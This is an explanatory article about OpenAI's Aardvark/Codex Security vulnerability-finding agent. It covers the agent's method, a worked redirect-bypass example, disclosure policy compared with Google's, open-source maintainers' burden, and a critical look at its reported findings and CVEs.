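# OpenAI's Aardvark: an AI agent that finds and patches software vulnerabilities

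## Aardvark at its launch in October 2025: what it is and how it works

Aardvark is an AI agent that searches a codebase for security flaws, tries to trigger the ones it suspects, and proposes repairs. An agent in this sense is a language model running in a loop with tools that let it read files, run commands, and use the results to choose its next step. OpenAI announced Aardvark on October 30, 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It ran on GPT-5, the general-purpose model OpenAI had released that August. OpenAI renamed it Codex Security on March 6, 2026.

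OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* opened a private beta for selected partners. OpenAI's *Aardvark Private Beta Interest Form* required applicants to keep their code on GitHub Cloud, a hosted service for storing code and reviewing changes, and to use the agent and give feedback on it. In return, OpenAI promised not to train its models on the code they shared. The agent had already been running for several months on OpenAI's own code and that of some outside partners. The Hacker News reported that Google had announced a similar agent, CodeMender, earlier that October.

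### Vulnerabilities and the usual ways of finding them

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone break a security property the software should keep. It might let a stranger read a customer's records or run commands on a server that should only serve web pages. An exploit is the input or code that uses the vulnerability to do harm or gain access. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that someone can trigger the flaw.

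Many publicly known vulnerabilities have a CVE identifier, a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. CVE-2024-29041, for example, is a flaw in Express, a popular framework for building web servers. The US government's record of it, NIST's *CVE-2024-29041 Detail*, describes the flaw, lists the affected and fixed versions, and gives a medium severity score of 6.1 out of 10. The catalogue gained more than 40,000 entries in 2024, by OpenAI's count.

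People find such flaws by reading code, and automated tools have long helped them. Static analysis, which security teams call static application security testing (SAST), checks code against rules without running it. Much of it works by tracing data. The tool marks sources, where untrusted input enters a program, and sinks, where bad input can do damage, such as a database query or an operating system command. It then looks for a path from a source to a sink along which nothing cleans or checks the data. This works on very large codebases but involves some approximation, because a program can choose which function to call next while it is running, and static analysis can't observe that choice.

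Fuzzing, by contrast, runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. A crash is solid evidence of a bug, and the tester already has the input that caused it. But fuzzing catches only the failures it has been set up to detect. If it is set up to detect only crashes, it will miss a bug that shows one customer another customer's invoices without crashing the program.

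OpenAI's headline figure for Aardvark at launch was 92% recall on test repositories. Recall is the share of the real flaws present that a tool finds. The figure does not measure precision, which is the share of a tool's reports that are real flaws. Precision also matters because an engineer has to spend time on each false positive, a report of a flaw that is not real, before dismissing it.

OpenAI presented Aardvark as working roughly as a human researcher does, by reading code, identifying a possible flaw, and writing and running tests. The company wrote that the agent "does not rely on" fuzzing, or on software composition analysis, which checks a project's third-party components against lists of known flaws.

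### The four stages

OpenAI named four stages in Aardvark's process at the launch. They have stayed much the same since, but most of the detail about them comes from material OpenAI published in 2026.

The first stage reads the whole repository, including its recorded history, and produces a threat model, which describes what the system protects, whom it trusts and where an attacker can reach it. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*, part of the 2026 documentation, includes a sample a few lines long. The sample describes a public interface for account changes that accepts file uploads, relies on an internal service to check identities and passes billing changes to another. It marks the identity checks, upload handling and trust between services for special attention.

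The launch announcement did not mention users editing the threat model. By March 2026 they could, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, and their edits change what later scans look for and how they rank it. Edits are useful because code does not record everything its owners know. Flavio Copes, a programmer who wrote *How to scan your code with the Codex Security CLI*, describes a site where a public identifier is harmless but the web address of a course works like a password, which nobody could safely infer from the code. When a user raises or lowers the importance of a finding, the agent can also use that correction to refine the threat model for the next run.

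In the second stage, the agent looks for flaws. It reads a commit, which is one recorded change to the codebase, against the rest of the repository and the threat model. When it suspects a vulnerability, it explains the flaw step by step and annotates the relevant lines. When a team first connects a repository, the agent also scans past commits for existing flaws. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup*, also from 2026, says that users choose how far back this scan goes and that the agent starts with the newest commits. The first scan can take hours, and Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code* reported that it takes several days in some cases, depending on the size of the codebase.

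OpenAI wrote at the launch that about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs in its testing. At that rate, a busy company making thousands of commits a week would introduce bugs in dozens of them, which is a reason for Aardvark to check every commit. But the figure covers bugs of all kinds, and most bugs are not vulnerabilities, so it is a poor guide to how many security flaws Aardvark will find.

The third stage is validation. The agent takes a suspected flaw and tries to trigger it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can run without affecting other systems. If the attempt works, the user gets the finding along with the steps that set it off. The launch announcement had little more than that. OpenAI has since published working instructions for validating a suspected flaw, and the copy in a public registry, Tessl's *validation*, gives a fair idea of what the agent does:

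- It first writes down up to five criteria that would settle the matter, and identifies the attacker's input, the dangerous operation and the conditions the attack needs.
- For a suspected crash or memory error, it tries to build a debug version of the program and crash it. If that fails, it can turn to tools such as Valgrind and AddressSanitizer, which watch a running program for illegal uses of memory, or step through the program with a debugger.
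- For other flaws it adapts an existing test, or attacks the program through a real entrance such as a web request or an uploaded file.
- If none of this is feasible for a reasonable effort, it falls back on tracing the code by reading, and records what it could not prove.

The agent also considers users' past corrections at this stage. If a user has dismissed a matching finding as a false positive, the agent reads the reason but may drop the new finding only if that reason still holds for the current code.

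In the fourth stage, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes a patch, and Aardvark scans it before attaching it to the finding. A person then decides whether to accept the patch, a step OpenAI advertised at launch as "one-click patching." OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*, written after Aardvark was renamed, states that the product never changes code automatically. The 2026 version of this stage has more explicit checks. According to OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings*, the agent reruns the original attack against the patched code, confirms that legitimate uses still work, and tries nearby variations of the attack.

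### An example: the redirect check that does not work

The following case is an illustration, not something Aardvark found. It builds on a pattern that OpenAI described in *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report*, a March 16, 2026 post about the agent's methods.

After visitors log in, a website redirects them to an address contained in the link they clicked. A scammer could send out links that start at the trusted site and lead to a fake one, so the site's code accepts an address only if it starts with `https://example.com` and contains no "@". After this check, the code decodes the address and sends the browser there.

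Decoding is needed because some characters in web addresses are written as a percent sign followed by two digits or letters. For example, "@" becomes `%40`. The site's programmers were right to worry about "@", because in a web address the text between the two slashes and an "@" is a user name, and the real host comes after the "@".

Now the swindler submits `https://example.com%40evil.test`, which passes because it starts with the required text and contains no "@". The code then decodes it to `https://example.com@evil.test`, and the browser treats "example.com" as a user name and goes to evil.test.

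In the first stage, a good threat model of this site would list the redirect address as untrusted input and record the rule that visitors should go only to pages on example.com. In the second stage, the agent would read the commit that added the redirect, compare the code with the rule, and find that the check comes before a step that changes the address. This would be only a suspected vulnerability, since the check might still be good enough.

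Validation has to settle that, and OpenAI's March 2026 post describes three techniques that apply. One is to cut out the smallest piece of code that contains the problem, here the check and the decoding, and write a small fuzzer for that piece alone. The fuzzer could take valid addresses, swap characters for their percent forms, and report any address that passes the check but ends up at a foreign host. It would hit on `%40` quickly, with no need to start the website at all. (This is also how to square the post with OpenAI's statement that the agent does not rely on fuzzing. The agent finds its suspects by reading, and uses fuzzing to test a particular one.)

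The second technique uses z3, a solver: a program that takes a set of constraints and looks for values that satisfy all of them. For the redirect, the agent would ask for an address *a* such that

1. *a* starts with `https://example.com`;
2. *a* contains no "@";
3. the host of decode(*a*) is not example.com.

If the solver returns an address, an attacker can use it to defeat the check. If it proves that none exists, the check is sound, provided the agent wrote the decoding and parsing rules correctly. OpenAI considers the solver most useful for integer overflows, where a number grows too large for its storage and wraps around. Suppose a program reserves 16 bytes for each of *n* records and computes the total in 32 bits. The solver can search for an *n* that makes the total too small. With *n* = 2²⁸, the product is exactly 2³², which wraps to zero, so the program reserves no memory for the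 268 million records it then writes. Random testing could run for a long time without trying that number.

The third technique is a full proof of concept. The agent starts the site in the sandbox, requests the malicious link, and checks where the response sends the browser. OpenAI calls this the best proof available. The first two techniques examine only a piece of the program or a description of it, so they can miss another part of the real site that would block the attack.

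A correct patch decodes the address, parses it into its parts, and requires the host to be exactly example.com and the scheme to be https. It then redirects to the same parsed address without decoding it again. Just swapping the two original steps, so that the code decodes before it checks, would stop `%40` but still allow `https://example.com.evil.test`. That address starts with the required text and contains no "@", but it belongs to whoever owns evil.test. Both patches would pass a test that only reran the original attack, so the later practice of trying nearby variations is useful.

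The Express flaw mentioned above, which OpenAI cites, is a real vulnerability similar to this example. Express encoded an address after the application had checked it, so malformed addresses could bypass a properly written list of permitted sites. The advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-rv95-896h-c2vc* (2024), recommends much the same fix, which is to parse the address before passing it to the redirect.

### Why OpenAI did not start from a static analysis report

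A static analysis tool can trace the untrusted address through the check and the decoding to the redirect. If its rules count the check as a defence, it misses the flaw. Otherwise it raises an alarm, but it would raise the same alarm over the correctly patched version. Whether the redirect is safe depends on which addresses the check lets through and what decoding then does to them, and tracing the route doesn't show that. A rule against decoding after a check would catch this flaw, but it wouldn't catch the problem with `example.com.evil.test`, which doesn't depend on the order of the steps.

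Some flaws arise because a program relies on an assumption that is not always true, rather than because a dangerous value reaches a dangerous operation. OpenAI mentions missing permission checks and workflows that let a user skip a step.

Static analysis is not enough on its own, and OpenAI gives three reasons why the agent should not even start from a static analysis report. First, a list of findings could lead the agent to places where another tool has already looked, and away from kinds of flaw that tool cannot represent. Second, the list contains hidden assumptions about which checks work and which inputs are safe, so the agent may end up confirming or dismissing the tool's claims instead of investigating the code. Third, if the agent starts from another tool's output, OpenAI cannot tell what the agent found for itself, which makes the agent harder to measure and improve.

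The first two reasons are plausible claims about how language models behave, but the post reports no experiment comparing an agent with such a list to one without it. The third is a good reason for OpenAI as a developer but a weak one for a customer, who wants the flaws found, whichever tool finds them. A customer could also avoid most of the difficulty by running both tools separately and merging the results.

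OpenAI would probably not object to that. In the same post, it says that static analysis is still very good at enforcing coding standards and at catching simple source-to-sink flaws and known patterns at scale, and that ready-made findings can help with narrow, familiar kinds of bug. Since the renaming, OpenAI has also offered a separate workflow for teams with many existing reports. In OpenAI's *Triage a backlog*, the agent treats each finding from other scanners as an unproven claim and checks it against the code.

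### Two limits of the method

Aardvark and its successor can report different findings when run twice on the same code, whereas a conventional scanner with fixed rules normally gives the same report. Liran Tal, who writes about software security, attributes this to the agent's loop, in which the model processes only part of the repository at any time and the order in which it reads files can change its conclusions. According to Copes, a finding can disappear from a later report while the bug is still there, so a team has to test for a flaw directly to know whether it has fixed it.

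OpenAI's *Run a deep security scan* recommends a slower mode for users who want less variation between scans. The published instructions for this mode, in Tessl's *deep-security-scan*, show that it runs several complete scans independently and combines their findings. If one scan had a 60% chance of catching a given flaw, three independent scans would catch it with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. But the scans all use the same model, so repetition doesn't help with flaws that the model misses every time, for example because it always misreads the code in the same way.

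The other limit is that validation can fail even when a flaw is real, because the sandbox may lack a database, a password, or some internal service that the attack needs. OpenAI has described this step cautiously from the start. At launch it said Aardvark would "attempt" to trigger a flaw, and by March 2026 it said the agent tested findings in a sandbox "where possible". The later instructions explicitly tell the agent not to treat a failed setup as evidence against a finding. Techzine reported that the product keeps logs of suspected flaws that failed the sandbox test, so that developers can revisit any it wrongly dismissed.

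Some findings are therefore backed by an attack that worked, and others by a careful reading of the code. OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan*, part of the documentation published after the renaming, describes how each finding comes with its validation method and any remaining "proof gaps". The user has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. In the launch announcement, OpenAI promised few false positives and put less emphasis on how much of this judgement users would still have to make.

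## How OpenAI reports flaws in other people's software

OpenAI runs Aardvark on software that other people maintain, mostly open-source projects, and has to decide whom to tell about the flaws the agent finds and when. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, which means privately telling the people responsible for the software so that they can fix the flaw before it becomes public. In an open-source project, these people are the maintainers, many of them volunteers, who decide which changes enter the code.

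On June 9, 2025, more than four months before it announced Aardvark, OpenAI published a policy for reporting flaws in other people's software. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI's systems had already found unknown flaws in such software, and that the company expected them to find more bugs, and more complex ones. Because these might take closer collaboration and more time to fix, OpenAI left its disclosure timelines "open-ended by default".

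### The policy step by step

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), in the version of September 22, applies to open-source and commercial software, whether a person or an agent found the flaw. The process runs as follows:

1. OpenAI confirms that the flaw affects security and writes a report. This typically covers what an attacker could do, which versions have the flaw, and how to reproduce it, with a proof of concept where possible.
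2. A security engineer checks the report for accuracy and reproducibility before it leaves the company. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer does the checking.
3. OpenAI reports the flaw privately, generally by whatever procedure the recipient has set up. It prefers a security email address or GitHub's private reporting, avoids public bug trackers by default, and generally stays out of bug bounty programmes, which pay for reports.
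4. When the flaw becomes public, the credit goes to "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark", and sometimes to a particular person or system.

The credit line has changed with the product's name. The most frequent credit mentioning OpenAI in CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits*, a Luxembourg database, is "OpenAI Codex Security (kylebot)", which appears on 59 advisories.

There is no step for publication on a set date. OpenAI usually waits for the maintainer to agree, but it may publish without consent if:

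- there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw;
- contacting the maintainer seems futile, for instance because nobody answers;
- the maintainer is unlikely to act, or has not acted with "appropriate diligence";
- publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, third parties or the public interest;
- the law requires it.

OpenAI says it may also go ahead if timelines shift, or if it and the maintainer materially disagree about the severity or the patch. It may pass a report to government bodies such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It also reserves the right to depart from the whole policy, and nobody is entitled to rely on it.

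Those exceptions are broad and depend on OpenAI's judgement. Finders and maintainers often disagree about severity, so OpenAI could publish a flaw that a maintainer wants kept secret, or never tell users about one. There seems to be no public case of OpenAI publishing a flaw against a maintainer's wishes, so outsiders can only guess how long it would wait for a slow maintainer.

### Google's 90 days

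Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, gives a vendor 90 days to get a patch to its users. Under this *90+30 policy*, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, or on day 90 if the vendor misses the deadline. A vendor that is nearly ready can ask for up to 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has 7 days instead of 90. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero also names the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting the flaw, without giving technical details.

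Suppose a researcher reports a flaw on March 1 and the vendor takes 200 days to fix it. Under Google's rules, the public would learn by about March 8 that the product had an unfixed flaw, and would learn the details on May 30. Attackers would then have 110 days to use those details before the fix. Under OpenAI's rules, users would probably hear nothing until mid-September, and until then their safety would depend on nobody else finding the flaw.

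Google Project Zero (2019) cites its researchers' experience to defend the 90-day deadline. For more than a decade, they had let vendors choose the date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. As of July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws within the deadline. Vendors would have made some of those fixes in time anyway, so the figure doesn't measure the deadline's effect. Better evidence is that one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period and another doubled the regularity of its security updates.

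Publishing an unfixed flaw could help attackers. Google Project Zero says it rarely does, because an attack needs a chain of flaws and a report normally covers only one. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could, it argues, find a substitute for that one. This argument relies on exploits being hard to build, and building them is getting easier. *Daybreak* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber model scored 39.5% on a benchmark that tests whether agents can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits.

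But AI also makes it riskier to keep a flaw private, because an attacker's agent may find the same flaws as OpenAI's. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) was "sorely tempted" to assume that any flaw reported from research with a language model is "trivially discoverable by others". If that is even roughly right, a long private period protects users less than it used to. OpenAI justified its open-ended timing by citing AI's improvement at finding bugs, but that improvement is also a reason to disclose sooner.

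The best argument for leaving the disclosure date open is that many software projects have very few developers. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects they studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. A deadline works on a large vendor because the vendor can move staff to the problem, but a volunteer project may have nobody to move, in which case the flaw's details are published before the fix. OpenAI made much the same point when it launched Aardvark, writing that rigid timelines "can pressure developers".

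Google announces when it has reported a flaw in a given product. OpenAI's policy has no such step, though OpenAI could add one without imposing deadlines on small teams. Under the policy, OpenAI's disclosure team checks whether the company uses the affected software and, if so, brings in its own teams. OpenAI may therefore be able to protect itself for months against a flaw that other users have no way of knowing about. Google's Project Zero, by contrast, typically withholds its reports even from the rest of Google until publication.

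### The maintainers' objection

Volunteers' more basic complaint was that they could not keep up. In August 2025, Niedermayer (2025) told fellow FFmpeg developers in *fuzzer and security issues* that a continuous stream of security issues was helping to delay their next release. FFmpeg is a mostly volunteer project, and Chrome, Firefox and YouTube use its audio and video code. The backlog he counted came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, but he noted that fully AI-generated reports were now also arriving from Big Sleep, Google's bug-finding agent.

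The quarrel became public that October. Big Sleep had found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for a format used in the opening frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a video game from 1995. The developers fixed the flaw but called the report "CVE slop", according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. They also asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to "run AI to find security issues in people's hobby code" and leave the fixing to volunteers.

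Others took Google's side. In TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard argues that publishing vulnerability information serves the public good even if it burdens maintainers for a while. A flaw in an obscure decoder can still be harmful, since an attacker can choose which file to send.

OpenAI's policy addresses half of FFmpeg's complaint. It sets no disclosure deadline, but it doesn't promise a patch either. OpenAI's list of what a typical report contains doesn't include one, which is odd given that writing patches is a large part of Aardvark's purpose. Many people in open source now consider including a patch basic courtesy. When another participant in the mailing-list thread urged anyone going public with a flaw to have their AI write a possible fix too, Stanley agreed.

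Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, has given the fullest first-hand account of the burden. In May 2025 he was angry about "AI slop", meaning plausible-sounding but worthless reports. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Stenberg compared these reports to an attack that floods a server with traffic, and wrote that curl had not yet received a single valid security report made with AI help.

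A year later, Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the quality of the reports was higher than ever, but that they were arriving at four to five times the rate of 2024, more than one a day. For each one, the team has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, and write an advisory. He was spending almost all his days on this work, and for the first time his wife had raised concerns about his hours.

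curl then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026, a break that Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Customers with paid support contracts kept full service. No new company signed up to get around the pause, although Stenberg had spent years asking curl's commercial users for money to pay more developers.

### What OpenAI has offered maintainers

At Aardvark's launch, OpenAI said it planned to scan selected non-commercial open-source projects for free. In March 2026 it began admitting maintainers to Codex for OSS, a programme that gives them free ChatGPT accounts, code review and Codex Security. OpenAI said maintainers had told it they were getting too many low-quality reports, so it was focusing on findings they could trust and act on quickly.

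That description was fair for 2025, but Stenberg says it was becoming outdated for curl that same month, as accurate reports began to arrive in large numbers. Better filtering can't help much with accurate reports, because each one still needs a fix. Maintainers can at least set the pace by running the tool themselves. curl had already done this with Codex Security and two rival AI tools, and Stenberg credits the three together with two to three hundred bug fixes over eight to ten months.

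Patch the Planet, which OpenAI launched on June 22, 2026, comes closer to what maintainers had asked for. OpenAI runs it with the security firm Trail of Bits as part of its cyber defence programme, Daybreak. An engineer from the firm first asks the maintainers what they need, then spends a week on their project using OpenAI's models and Codex Security. Engineers reproduce each security finding, remove duplicates and correct the severity before a maintainer sees it. They also write patches. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to handle disclosure.

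OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that this work is necessary because frontier models also produce "a high volume of false positives". Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) adds that models given no guidance rate everything as critical. Documentation written for the particular project, including its threat model and severity criteria, helped most. Users of Codex Security therefore have good reason to edit the threat models it drafts.

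In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects. They submitted 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), and maintainers had merged 37 of them. They also filed 51 public issues, 19 of which were already fixed. These counts leave out most of the flaws the engineers reported privately, and also include new tests and other improvements that don't fix a vulnerability. The maintainers of the web library aiohttp wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours of a private report.

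curl's week was less dramatic. In *Daniel's week* (June 12, 2026), an email to followers of the project, Stenberg reported that it had produced 22 issues. The curl team treated one as a confirmed vulnerability. The others were bugs, unclear documentation and "a few false positives", so some errors had got past the engineers. Still, 22 items from someone who stays to help are easier to handle than 22 from strangers.

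Trail of Bits has since published a larger, undated tally covering 72 codebases:

| Status | Issues | Share of those reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Awaiting a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written, not yet merged | 207 | 10% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |

Maintainers had accepted about 70% of the patches, which is a good sign for their quality. But two thirds of the issues still had no patch, even though the programme was set up to deliver patches along with findings and had paid specialists and OpenAI's strongest cyber models.

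The maintainers' comments that Trail of Bits displays are all favourable, as one would expect on a page inviting projects to apply. One maintainer writes that other AI-generated reports usually identify a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". Another is pleased to have hundreds of actionable bug reports, though that many reports also take a lot of work to handle. Participants get six months of ChatGPT Pro and credits for using OpenAI's models, but the listed benefits don't include money to hire developers, which Stenberg asked for.

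### When a project wants reports in public

Since October 26, 2026, curl has told researchers to file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public GitHub issues and to report only high and critical ones privately. In a post on the same blog as *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg explains that the maintainers are close to the limit of what they can handle, and that making reports public lets more people help assess them and check fixes. He concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit flaws, but sees no way to avoid this.

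OpenAI's policy did not anticipate curl's procedure, which now sends most flaws to a public tracker. Under the policy, OpenAI avoids public trackers by default but generally follows the recipient's procedure. The words "by default" probably leave it free to use curl's tracker. If it does, it would rarely have to decide how long to wait before publishing a curl flaw, because Stenberg estimates that more than 90% of the reports curl has received in recent years were below high severity.

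## What the agent has found, and how well it has been tested

Most of the evidence on how well Aardvark works comes from OpenAI. The company has published a benchmark score, totals from customers' scans, a list of CVE identifiers and the results of a security drive on its own systems. The CVE list can be checked against maintainers' advisories, and researchers at the University of Illinois published an independent test in October 2026.

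### The 92% benchmark

At the launch, OpenAI reported that Aardvark had found 92% of the vulnerabilities in a set of "golden" repositories, which are test repositories with known flaws. People had already found some of these flaws, and the testers had planted the rest. OpenAI did not publish the agent's precision, the number of repositories or flaws, or any other tool's score on the same code.

Recall doesn't account for false reports, so a tool that flagged every line of code would score 100%. Suppose the golden repositories contain 50 flaws and the agent finds 46, a recall of 92%. If it files 60 reports, 14 are false and its precision is 77%. If it files 500 reports with the same recall, 454 are false, its precision is about 9%, and an engineer reads about eleven reports for every real flaw.

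The score also depends on which flaws the testers choose. A planted flaw can be simpler than one a programmer makes by accident, and a known flaw may have appeared in the model's training data. Another tool's score on the same test would have shown how hard it was.

### Scan totals and falling noise

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the agent had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in its testers' repositories over the previous 30 days. It had produced 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones, or about one critical finding for every 1,500 commits and one high-severity finding for every 114.

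OpenAI offered the low rate of critical findings as a sign that the agent picks out serious problems while "minimizing noise", but the rate can't show that without a count of the critical flaws present. If one commit in 10,000 contained a critical flaw, there would be 120 in the batch, and at least 672 of the 792 findings would be false or overrated. If one commit in 1,000 did, there would be 1,200, and the agent would have missed at least 408.

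A finding is the agent's report of a flaw, with a severity the agent assigned. It is unconfirmed until someone reproduces the flaw or the code's owner accepts it. OpenAI did not say how many of these 11,353 findings had passed the sandbox test or how many the testers had accepted.

OpenAI also said that during the beta, false positive rates fell by more than 50% across all repositories, the rate of findings with overstated severity fell by more than 90%, and noise fell by 84% "in one case". It did not publish the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many false positives remain. A 50% fall could take them from 80% of reports to 40%, or from 10% to 5%. The easiest way to cut false positives is to report fewer findings, but this also misses real flaws unless the agent gets better at telling the two apart. OpenAI didn't publish a new recall figure, which would have shown whether the agent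 was missing more real flaws.

Some of the agent's early finds were in OpenAI's own systems, including a critical flaw in the checks that keep customers' accounts separate. OpenAI says its security team patched that flaw within hours. Outsiders can't verify internal cases like this one, as they can with flaws in open-source projects.

### The CVE list

OpenAI had mentioned ten CVE identifiers at the launch without listing them. In March it counted fourteen, "with dual reporting on two", but its appendix lists sixteen. The likeliest explanation is that fourteen belong to OpenAI and the other two are flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that someone else also reported. The public records fit that reading:

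| Project | Identifier | Credited finder | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS | CVE-2025-32988 | OpenAI | Low |
| GnuTLS | CVE-2025-32989 | OpenAI, also spotted by OSS-Fuzz | Medium |
| GnuTLS | CVE-2025-32990 | David Aitel | Low |
| Thorium | CVE-2025-35430 to 35436 | OpenAI | Medium (all seven) |
| Gogs | CVE-2025-64175 | OpenAI | High |
| Gogs | CVE-2026-25242 | OpenAI | Medium |
| GnuPG | CVE-2026-24881 | OpenAI | High |
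| GnuPG | CVE-2026-24882 | None named in the release notice | High |
| OpenSSL | CVE-2025-15467 | Aisle Research | High |
| OpenSSL | CVE-2025-11187 | Aisle Research and Metadust | Moderate |

The ten identifiers OpenAI mentioned at launch are probably the three in GnuTLS and the seven in Thorium, since no others on the list were public by then.

OpenAI said it had reported "critical vulnerabilities" to GnuTLS, Gogs, Thorium and other projects, but the ratings in the table are lower. Excluding OpenSSL, three flaws are rated high, nine medium and two low. The strongest candidate for "critical" is the second flaw in Gogs, a program for hosting code on one's own server. The flaw let strangers upload files without logging in. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25242* (2026), it scores 6.9 out of 10 on the current version of the standard severity scale and 9.8 on the previous one. OpenAI also said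 it had reported flaws to OpenSSH, libssh, PHP and Chromium, but the appendix has no identifiers for those flaws.

Seven of the fourteen flaws are in Thorium, a malware analysis framework owned by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA (2025) published all seven in one advisory on September 16, which is why their numbers are consecutive. One let a logged-in attacker change which groups people belonged to. Another let anyone send unlimited verification emails to a user waiting for approval. A third crashed the service when someone asked it to split a stream into pieces of size zero. These are real mistakes, but finding seven flaws in one codebase is weaker evidence of the agent's range than finding one in each of seven codebases would be.

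The two most impressive finds are in Gogs and GnuPG. Gogs lets users protect their accounts with a second login step and gives them recovery codes in case they lose their phone. Fluid Attacks' *Authentication mechanism absence or evasion In gogs.io/gogs* reproduces OpenAI's explanation that Gogs did not check whose recovery code was being used. An attacker who knew a victim's password could therefore get past the second step with a code from the attacker's own account. Fuzzing tends to miss this kind of broken assumption because nothing crashes. OpenAI's report is dated August 5, 2025, and the flaw became public six months later.

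GnuPG encrypts and signs email and files. An attacker could send it a message containing an oversized encrypted key, which the program would write past the end of a fixed-size block of memory. In an advisory quoted in *GnuPG security release* (James, 2026), the project warned that attackers could easily crash the program this way and could very likely run their own code remotely. OpenAI reported the flaw on January 18, 2026, and GnuPG released a fix nine days later. The oldest affected version was about three months old, so the agent, or the researchers using it, had caught a fairly new mistake.

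The credits don't make clear how much of this work the agent did. Most name "OpenAI Security Research", which could mean a person, a model or both. GnuTLS credits one flaw to David Aitel, and OpenAI lists a Dave Aitel among the contributors to Aardvark's launch. The version of Aardvark that OpenAI launched probably did not find that flaw, because Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32990 gnutls* (2025) has an entry for it dated April 15, almost four months before OpenAI released GPT-5. The clearest evidence that a model was involved is the entry "Discovered via GPT5" in the timeline of the Gogs upload report, which Corgea's *Unauthenticated File Upload in Gogs* reproduces.

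*OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) credits Aisle Research with reporting all twelve flaws that OpenSSL disclosed on January 27, including the two that OpenAI says it also reported. AISLE attributes all twelve to its own autonomous analyser. For CVE-2025-11187, the advisory also names a second, independent reporter from Metadust, so OpenSSL evidently does acknowledge duplicate reports, yet it doesn't mention OpenAI. OpenAI may have reported the two flaws too late to get credit, but there is no public confirmation that it reported them.

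Google's OSS-Fuzz had also found one of the GnuTLS flaws, so at least three of the sixteen flaws had more than one finder. This somewhat supports Stanley's suspicion that others can easily rediscover flaws found with a language model.

### An off-by-one error in GnuTLS

One flaw on the list, CVE-2025-32990, is in certtool, a command-line program that comes with GnuTLS, a library for encrypted connections. Certtool creates certificates from a template file of settings, some of which can have many values. For these settings, it keeps a list of pointers, which are the memory addresses of the values, and puts a null pointer after the last one to mark the end. The code reserved memory for the maximum number of entries but not for the end marker.

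Suppose the maximum is 128 and each pointer takes 8 bytes. The program reserves 1,024 bytes, and a template with enough values fills all of them. The null pointer then goes into the next 8 bytes, which belong to something else. It is always written as zeros, so an attacker can't choose the contents, and the most likely result is a crash.

The fix is to reserve room for one more pointer, but the first version of this one-line patch reserved too little memory. It changed `malloc(sizeof(char *) * MAX_ENTRIES)` to `malloc(MAX_ENTRIES + 1)`, which leaves out the size of a pointer. With a maximum of 128 entries, that reserves 129 bytes, enough for only 16 pointers, so the buffer would overflow much sooner than before. A reviewer noticed the mistake, and Ueno (2025), in *GnuTLS*, replied "Good catch", corrected the line and added a test.

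GnuTLS rated the severity of this flaw as low, according to Coopersmith (2025) in *gnutls 3.8.10 fixes 4 CVEs*. Red Hat rated it medium, and OSV's *CVE-2025-32990* (2025) lists it as high, at 8.2 out of 10. The analysis behind the 8.2, recorded in NVD's *CVE-2025-32990*, assumes an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network without any help from the user. But certtool has to be run by someone, usually on a template they wrote themselves, so GnuTLS's rating is more realistic. Since experts disagree this much about one small bug, the agent's own severity labels on thousands of findings deserve some caution.

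### Fixed findings and OpenAI's internal sprint

On June 22, 2026, OpenAI reported that since March, Codex Security had scanned more than 30 million commits in over 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had judged over 500,000 to be fixed.

OpenAI did not explain how the system automatically judges that a finding has been fixed. If it counts a finding as fixed when a later scan no longer reports it, the total of fixed flaws will include some that are still there, because the agent's findings can change from one run to the next. OpenAI also left out the total number of findings and the number that users had dismissed, which would show how often users agreed with the agent.

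OpenAI has published more about a security sprint on its own systems. It called an internal "code red", and more than 250 people used its latest cyber models to find, check and fix vulnerabilities across over 100 service areas. On the first day they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues. The sprint grew into a continuous process that OpenAI calls its Defense Factory. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, which the company had published by September 2026, includes these results:

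- 37% of findings were duplicates;
- agents reproduced 19.5% of findings on running software;
- the false positive rate after that step was 0.81%;
- staff rolled back 0.53% of the fixes, all of which Codex had written.

These figures reflect the whole process, not just Codex Security, because OpenAI combined the agent's scans with other analysis and existing vulnerability reports.

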